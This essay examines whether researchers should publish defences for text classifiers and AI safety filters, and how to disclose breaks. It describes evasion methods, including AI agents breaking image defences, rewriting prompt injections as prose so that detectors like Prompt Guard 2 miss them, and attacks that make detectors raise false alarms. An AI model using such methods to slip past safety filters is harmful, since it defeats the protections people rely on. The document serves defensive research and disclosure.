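The principle also depends on having a key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and knowing the cipher's design does not help an attacker guess which one is in use. Text defences have no real equivalent. The closest thing in DiffuseDef is the random seed, the number from which a computer generates the noise. The seed should stay secret, because an attacker who knew it in advance could treat DiffuseDef as an ordinary classifier with no randomness. But an attacker can average the results of repeated queries without knowing the seed. Each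 extra bit in a key doubles the work of guessing it and adds almost no work for the owner, but adding noise to slow an attacker down may make the classifier worse.

A defender can also keep the model's weights (its trained parameters) secret, which slows attackers down but does not provide the kind of security that a secret key does. The full set of weights is large and hard to guess, and without it attackers cannot compute exact gradients. They can still train a similar model of their own and hope that the two share errors. If the weights leak, the defender has to retrain, and the new model may well make many of the same mistakes.

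A delay can still be worthwhile. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's contrast between cases where disclosure improves security and cases where it does not. An army does not publish the location of its land mines because outsiders could teach it little in return, whereas programmers often gain from publishing their code because software flaws are hard to hide and outsiders prompt repairs.

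Hiding a text filter's design helps less if anyone can send the filter thousands of messages and see what happens. Google kept the design of Model Armor secret, but attackers who could keep testing it still got through. Secrecy is most useful for services that also limit testing, by allowing users few attempts and giving slow or vague feedback.

### Paper, code and weights

Authors can publish a paper alone, add the code, or add both the code and the trained weights. Each gives attackers something different.

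| What the authors publish | What an attacker gains | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | An idea of where to attack, such as averaging over the noise | A working version of the defence, including details the paper omits |
| Paper and code | The exact procedure, and a way to train a copy for practice | Training data, and a copy that makes the same errors as the target |
| Paper, code and weights | Exact gradients for the published model | A target that uses those weights |

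Publishing an insight, code or model weights helps different attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who can apply an idea but could not have discovered it. A new insight helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled attackers more, since experts could rebuild it from the paper, and weights most help people who cannot afford to train a model.

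Training a classifier the size of BERT takes little compute, so publishing the weights usually adds little to the risk of attack. It adds a great deal if a company uses the published weights unchanged, because anyone can then download the company's model and practise attacking it in private.

A defence's code probably helps attackers more than its paper does. For instance, the formulas in the DiffuseDef paper do not fully explain its results, and an attacker would have to read the code to find out how much noise the defence actually uses. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can break published image defences, provides some direct evidence. Giving an agent the paper as well as the code did not help, and sometimes made it less successful. The team says its agents got stuck too early for the description to be useful. It also cites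 the 2020 study of thirteen defences, which argued that human attackers learn more from a defence's code than from an imperfect description of it.

Much of the published code is hard to run, though. The benchmark team identified 211 papers that proposed clearly distinct defences and linked to code. After a few hours' work on each, it could reproduce only 46, usually because software libraries were outdated or instructions were missing. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 88 papers on attacking and defending machine learning from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and reports that only half released their code. Publication tells attackers how a defence works, but turning that into an attack often takes more effort when the code is missing or hard to run.

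### Attacks built by AI agents

AI agents could do much of that work. AutoAdvExBench contains 51 implementations of defences from the 46 papers and 24 simplified versions of known defences that researchers at Google wrote as teaching exercises. The agent must write a program that alters 1,000 images within a set limit. Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken when its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on unaltered ones.

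Their agent works in four stages:

1. Get the defended model to run.
2. Rewrite it so that the computer can calculate gradients.
3. Attack with a single gradient step, to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. Attack with many steps, as in PGD.

The best agent in March 2025 used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Of the 51 real defences, it got 31 running, made 22 differentiable, found a useful gradient for 13 and broke 11. In half of its 40 failures, it could not run the model. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the language models kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Agents also never found a way around obfuscated gradients, which have required the most ingenuity from human attackers.

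The results had improved by July 2025, when Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues presented the benchmark at ICML. Their strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the teaching exercises. Claude Opus 4 on its own broke 30% of the real defences, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%. These figures are more than a year old, and current models would probably do better, particularly at getting old code to run.

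A success on the benchmark isn't always a definitive break of the defence, because the team acknowledges that it may have chosen poor settings or used a simplified version. Some of the defences already had published attacks that could have been in the language models' training data, although giving an agent the earlier attack paper did not significantly improve its results. All the defences are for images, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well agents can attack text classifiers.

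*The AI That Broke Every AI Defense*, a company blog post (Emmermann, 2026), describes research on attacking language models in which Claude Opus 4.6 designed algorithms that outperformed more than 30 designed by people. The title overstates this result, because an attack can outperform other attacks without breaking every defence.

The attempts in the March 2025 tests cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Lower attack costs can increase or reduce the number of attackers for whom publication makes a difference. Suppose that breaking a spam filter takes $20,000 of expert time without published code and $8,000 with it. A spammer who expects to earn $10,000 attacks only if the code is public. If agents cut both costs by 90%, to $2,000 and $800, publication no longer affects that spammer's decision, but it does affect the decision of someone who expects to earn $1,000.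 The range of earnings for which publication matters is now much narrower, but it may include more people, because small frauds are probably more common than large ones.

Agents may also reduce the skill needed to use published code, so publication could help people who could not have run the code themselves. But if agents become good at finding weaknesses by querying a live system, attackers will depend less on publications. An early example is the search that usually beat MELON without any information about it.

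Defenders have access to the same tools, and could run one of these agents on their own code for a few dollars before publishing it. A failed attack would prove little, because the agents often fail for trivial reasons, but a successful one would expose a weakness before anyone relied on the defence.

### What real attackers do

Even an effective attack that takes little effort does no harm unless someone uses it. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI systems, and found no cases that came from adversarial examples or from attackers computing gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 pages, which experts then had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the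 training data. The team examined a small sample of the rest and found evasion techniques known for decades.

This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weak evidence that sophisticated attacks are absent. The experts saw only pages that the detector was uncertain about. The detector would have confidently labelled a well-built adversarial page harmless, so the experts would never have seen it. The incident database may also miss successful evasions, because they can go unnoticed. On whether real attackers compute gradients, the team writes, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

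Later papers repeat the claim but add little evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that detect network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the point that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients. It adds a practical reason to expect this, which is that outsiders cannot see such a system's parameters or query it freely. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some of them, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

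Cost is a likely explanation. *SpacePhish* (2022) argues that real attackers will try to evade a detector only if the benefits outweigh the costs. An attacker has little reason to compute gradients if a misspelling, which takes less work, gets past the filter. A large service may also have more than one filter. Facebook's spam system, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The early layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few messages reach the deep learning in the bottom layer. The system also delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which layer caught a message. A spammer who could evade one published classifier would still have to get past the other layers.

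Even so, real attackers do adapt. *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (2022) describes phishers as continually adjusting to detectors, often in very simple ways and with partial knowledge of them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could replace gradients with fuzzing, making random changes and keeping whichever works best. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries and, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, relied entirely on its knowledge of phishing.

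Attackers who work by trial and error can beat a defence without reading about it. Their success is a reason to doubt that published defences will hold, but it does not show that publication helped the attackers.

### Whether anyone relies on text defences

An attack designed for DiffuseDef can harm only people who depend on DiffuseDef or something very similar. There seems to be no public record of a company using DiffuseDef, SAFER or RanMASK in a live service. This may not mean much, because companies rarely describe their filters, but other evidence also suggests that such defences are not widely used. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose team included industry researchers, say that security practitioners have not made defences against adversarial machine learning a priority because attackers use simpler methods.

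The standard tests would give a company little reason to adopt these defences, since they involve tasks such as classifying news by topic, where few people would gain from making a sports story pass as world news. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, criticise the field for confusing security research with other uses of adversarial text, such as evaluating models or creating training data. They recommend testing on real security tasks and starting from what attackers want. A spammer, for example, wants a message to be delivered and understood, and doesn't mind if it looks odd.

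Chen and colleagues collected a set of security datasets, Advbench, and wrote a simple attack based on hand-made rules, which they report has more practical value than earlier methods. If they are right, defences tuned to subtle synonym swaps may protect against an attack that few attackers use. Publishing such a defence would then be of little use to either criminals or companies.

Published attacks reach people outside universities. The security company Dreadnode includes ready-made versions of TextFooler, TextBugger and several other attacks in its tools for testing AI systems. A toolkit like this could also make an adaptive attack on a text defence easy to run, but only if enough systems used the defence to make the attack worth including.

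The situation is different for language models, where users are probably more likely than in any other field to depend on recently published defences. Model Armor protects real customers, and companies that build agents need protection against prompt injection now, so they may adopt a new defence within months of publication, before anyone has tested it properly.

### Why researchers attack published defences

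Other researchers are the people most likely to build an adaptive attack on a new defence. They have the skills and the code, and they can publish a successful attack. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that attacks are easier to publish because authors need to show only that an attack works once, perhaps under favourable conditions. Reviewers expect a defence to work across different models, datasets and attackers without making the system slower or less accurate.

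Zhang tried to measure the imbalance using the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy. Each paper was labelled "attack", "defence" or "other" according to its main contribution, usually judged from its title and the survey's description. After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Security conferences and journals had published 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, or 2.10 to 1. AI venues had published 332 and 297, or 1.12 to 1, and at two of the largest AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, defence papers outnumbered attack papers.

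These ratios depend heavily on which surveys Zhang chose. Before duplicates are removed, the 16 lists add up to 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, or 1.40 to 1. One survey on black-box attacks contributes 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, and leaving it out lowers the ratio to 1.10. Leaving out instead a survey on certified robustness, with 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers, raises the ratio to 1.92.

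The count also covers only what surveys cite, as Zhang acknowledges, and it under-represents recent work. "Attack" includes more than breaking a published defence, such as finding out whether someone's data was in a training set. The figures are compatible with security researchers getting more credit for attacks, but they don't show how likely a particular defence is to be attacked.

Publishing a single defence may be unlikely to prompt an attack. Carlini and colleagues observe that researchers don't usually regard breaking one defence as a contribution. Successful attack papers tend to identify a new kind of failure and break eight, ten or thirteen defences together. This may explain why two years passed without a published adaptive attack on DiffuseDef. An attacker looking for academic credit would probably wait until there were enough similar text defences to break as a group.

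Researchers who break a defence normally publish the result, so users learn that it is weak. The attack becomes dangerous only if a criminal uses it against a system that still relies on the defence. A new attack designed for DiffuseDef would more likely come from a research group than from a spammer, and would do more to inform users than to harm them.

### What defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe make the most careful case for caution. They ask whether a publication does more to help people misuse a technology or to help others prevent misuse. The answer depends on how easily each side would have learned the same thing anyway and how well each can apply it. It also depends on whether a good fix exists and how quickly it can reach everyone who needs it.

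Software does well on all of these. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Locks do badly, as a researcher showed in 2003 by working out how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI often resembles locks more than software, because its misuse exploits ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They tentatively conclude that publication worsens security in a significant fraction of AI research, and more often than in computer security.

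Most of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples concern technology that is useful for attacks, but they also consider defences. Knowledge of how a detector works can help people avoid it, an effect they call transferability. Their example is Grover, an AI model that writes fake news articles. Its creators released it along with a detector. When the creators discarded the articles that the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe consider this a reason not to make the detector freely available.

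If a published detector catches 90 of every 100 fake articles, for example, a propagandist can run a private copy on 1,000 articles, throw away the 900 it catches and post the other 100. All 100 will get through on a website that uses the same detector. The propagandist needs only the published model, not gradients or special expertise. Someone without a copy could do the same by posting articles and seeing which get through, but the website could notice and block the account.

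Text classifiers are easier to replace than locks, because a company that runs one on its own servers can replace it for all users at once. But the company may have nothing better to replace it with, because retraining a classifier on one attack often leaves it open to another, whereas a software patch removes the flaw. By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, text defences therefore fall between software and locks.

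One good reply to the case for caution is that a classifier whose defence no longer works is usually about as vulnerable as it would have been without the defence, so users lose a benefit but are no worse off than before. Thermometer encoding is one exception, because it made an adversarially trained model weaker. More often, people come to harm because they trusted the defence too much, for example by removing human moderators after reading that accuracy under attack was 84.5%. Overstated claims cause that kind of harm, and authors can prevent much of it without keeping the method secret, by testing their defences properly and describing the results accurately.

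Publication is also how defenders find out which defences don't work. Carlini and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. If the inventors had kept these defences private, companies might have used some of them for years without knowing they were ineffective. Large companies can hire experts to test their filters, but smaller ones depend on public research to learn what works.

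Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that somebody else would soon have published the same idea. They recommend that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. For defences, this favours publication. If every team withheld its methods, nobody could compare them under common rules as the 2021 benchmark did, and attackers with access to live systems would still test the defences.

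The strongest counterexample is a defence that works only because attackers don't know about it. A company might notice that one gang's spam always contains the same odd punctuation and block every message that has it. Publishing the rule would soon make it useless. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences that stop only poorly informed attackers are still valuable, because most real attackers are poorly informed. The company should keep such a rule secret, and doing so does little harm to science. But a researcher who claims that a defence is robust is wrong if it fails once people understand it.

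Publishing a defence is most likely to do more harm than good when the defence depends on a narrow trick, many services use the same published weights, attackers can make money by getting past it, and operators are slow to update. DiffuseDef does not seem to meet these conditions. It is a general method that anyone can retrain, it has no known commercial users, and it was tested mainly on tasks that few criminals care about. Keeping it secret would have protected hardly anyone and would have prevented outsiders from running the adaptive attacks still needed to test it.

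## What researchers should disclose, to whom and when

A team that publishes a defence has to choose what to tell readers about the defence's weaknesses. Anyone who later breaks the defence has to decide whom to tell first, and whether to release the attack code as well as the result. Describing the weaknesses warns future users, and publishing a break corrects the original team's claim. Releasing the attack code lets other people repeat the attack without working it out for themselves.

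### Coordinated disclosure

In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw often reports it privately to whoever maintains the program. The maintainer checks the report and prepares a fix, and the two agree on when to make the flaw public. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives users a chance to install the fix before most attackers hear about the flaw.

It works best when one organisation controls the system, like the companies that promised fixes after the TextBugger team reported its attacks.

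A defence from a research paper usually has no vendor and no list of users. Anyone can download the DiffuseDef code, train a model and deploy it without telling Li and colleagues, so they couldn't warn those users individually. They may also have no fix to offer, but they could still correct the paper and post a warning where people download the code.

Whether delaying publication helps depends on what users can do in the meantime. Suppose the expected harm from a weakness is 1 unit per day while it is secret and 3 units per day once it is public, if everyone keeps using the defence. If a fix takes 30 days, publishing at once leads to 90 units of expected harm before the fix arrives, while telling the maintainer first leads to 30.

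If no fix is coming, users can protect themselves only by no longer relying on the defence, and they have little reason to do that until they hear it is broken. Suppose a share s of them stop as soon as the news is out. Publication then reduces the daily harm when

(1 − s) · b < a, or s > 1 − a/b

With the same numbers, more than two-thirds of users would have to react. The share is smaller if publication helps attackers less. In tests of MELON, knowing how the defence worked raised the attack success rate from 76% to 95%. If news of a break raised the harm in the same proportion, a/b would be 0.8, and publication would reduce harm once more than a fifth of users reacted. The real value of b could be higher, because some attackers might not have tried without the news. The calculation also leaves out what other researchers learn.

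Telling a defence's inventors about an attack before publishing it need not delay publication for long. Even when nobody can fix the defence, its inventors may spot a mistake in the attack.

### Notifying the original authors

Before submitting their 2020 study of thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues wrote to every team whose defence they had broken and offered to share code or adversarial examples so that each team could check the result. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not answer the first message.

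The paper calls this "responsible disclosure", but it did more to verify the results than to protect users. A team can run the adversarial examples through its own copy of the model to see whether the labels are wrong. It can also check that the attacker used the right version and stayed within the permitted changes. If the team agrees with the results, readers don't have to choose between two groups' conflicting numbers. The missing reply did not stop publication, and it shouldn't have, because any team could then block criticism of its work by not replying.

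Tramèr and colleagues also took care to be fair to the defences, testing each one under the threat model its inventors had chosen. They wrote that they were judging the original evaluations, not dismissing the underlying ideas, some of which might still improve robustness in another form.

They also disclosed how they had found the attacks. Earlier papers had typically shown only the final, successful attack, so readers could not learn how it was found or what had failed along the way. The team suspected that this was one reason other researchers' adaptive tests were incomplete. Their paper therefore goes through each defence from the first reading to the final attack, and they released the code for all thirteen. The inventors of every defence had also either published their source code or supplied it on request.

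### When people may be using the defence

Disclosure is harder for prompt injection detectors because they have vendors and are meant for live systems. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three that anyone can download, one from Protect AI and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Each detector estimates the probability that an input is an attack, and the system blocks the input if that probability is above a threshold. Biswas set each threshold so that the detector would block about 1% of harmless prompts in a standard collection, then used the same threshold on other kinds of input.

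The detectors missed between 69% and 97% of instructions hidden in documents that changed the model's behaviour without containing anything harmful, for example by telling it to answer in emoji. On average, they gave the attacks they missed a below 1% probability of being attacks. When Biswas reset the thresholds using harmless documents of the same kind, the detectors still missed 96% to 100% of these instructions, so the vendors would probably have to retrain the detectors rather than just adjust the thresholds.

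Biswas also had a language model rewrite 91 injections as ordinary prose. The share that Prompt Guard 2 missed rose from 59% to 99%, but the rewritten instructions were less effective. The original injections worked on the target model 38.5% of the time. After rewriting, 15.4% both got past the detector and worked.

That description probably overstates how much the rewriting helps an attacker. If Prompt Guard 2 missed effective and ineffective injections equally often, about 23% of the originals (0.593 × 0.385) would already have got past it and worked. An attacker could still gain something by trying both versions of each injection. The rewriting was most successful with the emoji instructions. Biswas calls these the most dangerous category because they worked most often, but an answer full of emoji does little harm in itself.

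Biswas did not notify the vendors privately. In the ethics section, Biswas treats the release of the paper, code and measurements as disclosure to everyone, including the detectors' maintainers. Biswas argues that the detectors and test data were already public, that earlier papers had described similar weaknesses, and that the study did not attack any hosted or proprietary system.

These are good reasons not to delay publication for long, but they don't explain why Biswas did not write to the vendors. The maintainers of a public model may not know about a weakness in it. A message would have taken little effort, and Protect AI and Meta could have checked the results or added a warning to their download pages. Biswas recommends that people keep using the detectors but stop treating a low score as a guarantee of safety. The vendors are well placed to pass that advice on to users, many of whom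 will never read the paper.

### What ethics statements commit authors to

DiffuseDef's warning had a predecessor in work on images. Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, train a classifier so that a second network cannot tell from its internal features whether an image has been attacked. They start from a known result about classifiers that face unfamiliar data:

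error under attack ≤ error on clean images + ½ · d + c

Here d measures how far the features of attacked images differ from those of clean ones, and c is a constant. Training is meant to make d small, but it can only do so for the attacked images it uses. A new attack may produce images with a much larger d, in which case the formula guarantees very little. The paper's limitations section accordingly warns that the model may not resist untested or future attacks. This warning is useful because it identifies what the evidence doesn't cover.

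The paper's ethics disclosure is weaker. In the submission checklist printed with it, Bashivan and colleagues answered "No" to whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society, explaining that their work might make models less vulnerable. But they added that the most likely bad outcome was that new defences "may encourage researching stronger attacks". They therefore named a risk while saying they had discussed none, and that risk is small if the researchers publish what they find.

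The checklist also has questions about limitations, code, error bars and the treatment of human subjects. It has none about whether the authors tried to break their own defence with an adaptive attack, or where readers should report a weakness. A team could answer every question honestly and still leave out the information that a user of the defence most needs. Bashivan's team tested nine well-known attacks using existing software packages.

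Papers that introduce attacks have to justify a more obvious risk. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes a way to discredit detectors of altered text. The attacker adds words that make the detector raise an alarm while the classifier still gives the right label. A moderator who sees many such alarms may conclude that the detector is useless and switch it off. Across several datasets and classifiers, the attack lowered the accuracy of three detectors by an average of 39 to 62 percentage points. In a study with three annotators, agreement with the detector was 87% on unaltered texts but only 41% on RedHerring texts.

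Rusert acknowledges that malicious users could adopt RedHerring and gives two reasons for publishing it anyway. Other researchers can study the attack and build defences, and the paper already supplies a simple one. The second reason depends on how well that defence works. It uses the classifier's confidence to decide whether to accept the detector's alarm. At a confidence threshold of about 0.9, it raised one detector's average accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9% to 82.6%, but lowered it from 96.8% to 88.9% on texts altered by an ordinary attack.

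But Rusert ran this test on texts that RedHerring had already produced, so the test was static. An attacker who knew about the check could look for words to add that trigger the detector and also keep the classifier's confidence below 0.9. Anyone who justifies releasing an attack by pointing to a remedy should say whether the remedy works against an attacker who has read about it.

| Work | What it makes public | Risk it acknowledges | Private notice |
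|---|---|---|---|
| Bashivan and colleagues | An image defence, with code and trained models | Research into stronger attacks | None mentioned |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Breaks of thirteen defences, with all attack code | Not a main topic of the paper | To all thirteen teams, before submission |
| Li and colleagues (DiffuseDef) | A text defence, with code | Attacks devised for DiffuseDef | None mentioned |
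| Rusert | An attack on three detectors, with code, and a simple defence | Malicious use of the attack | None mentioned |
| Biswas | Tests of three detectors, with code, including a rewriting attack | Help to attackers, judged smaller than the benefit to defenders | None, by choice |

Some of the missing notices are more serious than others. A team that publishes its own defence has no other inventor to inform, but Rusert could have notified the inventors of the three detectors, and Biswas could have notified two vendors. The statements are also almost entirely about the decision to publish. They include no commitment to record later breaks and no instructions for reporting one, although a defence may stay in use for years after its authors have moved on.

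### Limits that an average can hide

A paper can report accurate results and still hide a weakness by combining them. Biswas gives the example of calibration error, a common measure of whether a detector's probabilities can be trusted. To compute it, an evaluator groups inputs with similar scores and compares each group's average score with its actual share of attacks.

Suppose a detector receives 1,000 inputs, 10 of them attacks, and gives every input a score of 0.01. The average score matches the share of attacks, so the calibration error is zero, even though the detector has rated every attack as almost certainly harmless. If a detector confidently misses m attacks among N inputs, those misses can add no more than m/N to the overall error, however dangerous the attacks are. On one set of harmful injections, a version of Prompt Guard 2 had an error of 0.062 over all inputs and 0.907 on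 the attacks alone.

The same thing can happen with accuracy under attack. The FreeLB++ version of DiffuseDef averaged about 66% accuracy on film reviews across five attacks, but 28.2% under SemAttack alone. A real attacker can choose whichever method works best, so a paper should give the worst result as prominently as the best one.

### Naming defences that nobody has tested

Alotaibi and Ahmed's 2026 survey listed defences that no published adaptive attack had tested, including DiffuseDef, MaskPure and the earlier mask-and-fill method. They also listed CoDefend, which protects models that read both text and images. It purifies the image and adds a protective passage to the prompt, so they expect an effective attack would have to change both the image and the text.

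Such a list shows attackers where to look. Alotaibi and Ahmed reply that the papers they surveyed are already public, and that a clearer overview of the field helps defenders, evaluators and policymakers more than attackers, who could read several dozen papers anyway. That is a good answer for determined attackers, but a weaker one for people who would read one survey but not fifty papers, and they may be the people a survey helps most. The survey's impact statement even presents easier transfer of attack methods from images to text as a benefit of the review.

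Alotaibi and Ahmed limit how much their survey helps attackers in two ways. They explain how attacks work but do not reproduce harmful prompts, model outputs or attack code. They also put testing existing defences ahead of designing stronger attack generators in their list of research questions.

On balance, the survey was right to name the defences. An attacker still has to build an attack on DiffuseDef, and knowing that nobody has published one makes that only slightly easier. Someone choosing a defence learns that its published accuracy has never been seriously tested, which could change their decision. If the survey had said only that "some defences" lacked adaptive tests, users would not have known which ones to be careful with.

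According to the survey, some teams release code immediately and others hold it back for a time. The survey doesn't favour either practice, but it says the field would benefit from a more uniform norm. It suggests that researchers who follow up its open questions consider contacting model providers before publishing, particularly if an attack also works on closed models that people already use.

### Full release, staged release and withholding

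Releasing everything lets other people check the result and use the attack to test the next defence. Tramèr and colleagues gave these reasons for publishing their code. Small teams benefit most, since they may not have the time or expertise to rebuild an attack from its description. The main objection is that code also helps attackers who could not have built the attack themselves, and nobody can take it back once it is out. This objection is weak for a defence with no known users, but much stronger for a detector that protects working systems.

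Saying that a release is not an attack tool does not answer the objection. Biswas writes that the study releases an evaluation harness and "not an attack toolkit", but the code is public and an appendix sets out the rewriting method in full, so a motivated reader could repeat it. Biswas also points out that the method is deliberately weak and that an attacker could rediscover it with modest effort, which is a better argument.

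In a staged release, researchers first inform whoever is responsible, then publish the finding, and release the code later. This gives vendors time to act and warns users early. Outsiders cannot verify the claim while the code is private, but researchers can reduce this problem by sharing the code with the original authors and a few independent testers. If no fix is possible, there may be no natural date for releasing the code, so researchers can announce a date and keep to it whether or not a fix exists.

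Withholding the code altogether makes most sense when an attack works against a live service, causes serious harm and has no remedy. But someone else may find the same attack while users still trust the system. Secrecy can also protect poor research, as it did when the JBShield team reported a failed adaptive attack without releasing the attack's code. Teams that claim to have tested their own defence should therefore release the attacks they used, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the defence was strong or the attacks were weak.

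Researchers can also explain an attack method while withholding the finished attack texts, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did in their survey. For language models, this often protects users without hindering research much. The successful attacks that Jain and colleagues replayed usually failed on other models, so researchers testing a different model mainly need the method.

When a text defence exists only in papers, it is usually best to write to its inventors, give them a few weeks to check the result, and then release everything. Findings about a vendor's detector should be released in stages, and working attack texts should stay private while the model they beat is in service. There is no good reason in any of these cases to hide a defence's failure for long, because users will keep relying on the defence until they know it has failed.

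### A better warning for DiffuseDef

The warning that someone might devise an attack specifically for DiffuseDef gives readers nothing to act on. A more useful one would start with the threat model. Li and colleagues call a classifier robust if it keeps giving the right answer within a specified number of attempts, so the warning should say how many attempts the attacker had. It should then list the attacks they tried and the ones they did not, advise people who might use the defence, and explain where to report a weakness. A version based on the published experiments could read:

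> The black-box results for DiffuseDef assume attackers who follow the 2021 benchmark's limits, which are up to 50 substitutes for each word, a similarity score of at least 0.84, changes to at most 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in a film review, and up to 50 queries for each token in the text. Accuracy may be lower against anyone who ignores these limits. The authors tested three black-box attacks (TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack) and two white-box attacks (T-PGD and SemAttack). On film reviews, the version built on FreeLB++ kept 82.1% accuracy under TextFooler and 28.2% under SemAttack. All five attacks are older than DiffuseDef. The authors have not tested an attack designed for it, such as one that averages scores or gradients over many draws of its noise, and accuracy under such an attack could be much lower. DiffuseDef is a research method tested on news topics, film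 reviews and matching questions with answers, but not on spam, fraud or abuse. It is not suitable as the only protection against people who have something to gain by evading it. Anyone planning to use it in a live system should first test it on their own data with an adaptive attack, and should keep human review and other filters in place. Weaknesses can be reported on the issues page of the code repository, but the authors ask to be told privately first if an attack affects a system that people are using. They will list confirmed attacks at the top of the repository's front page.
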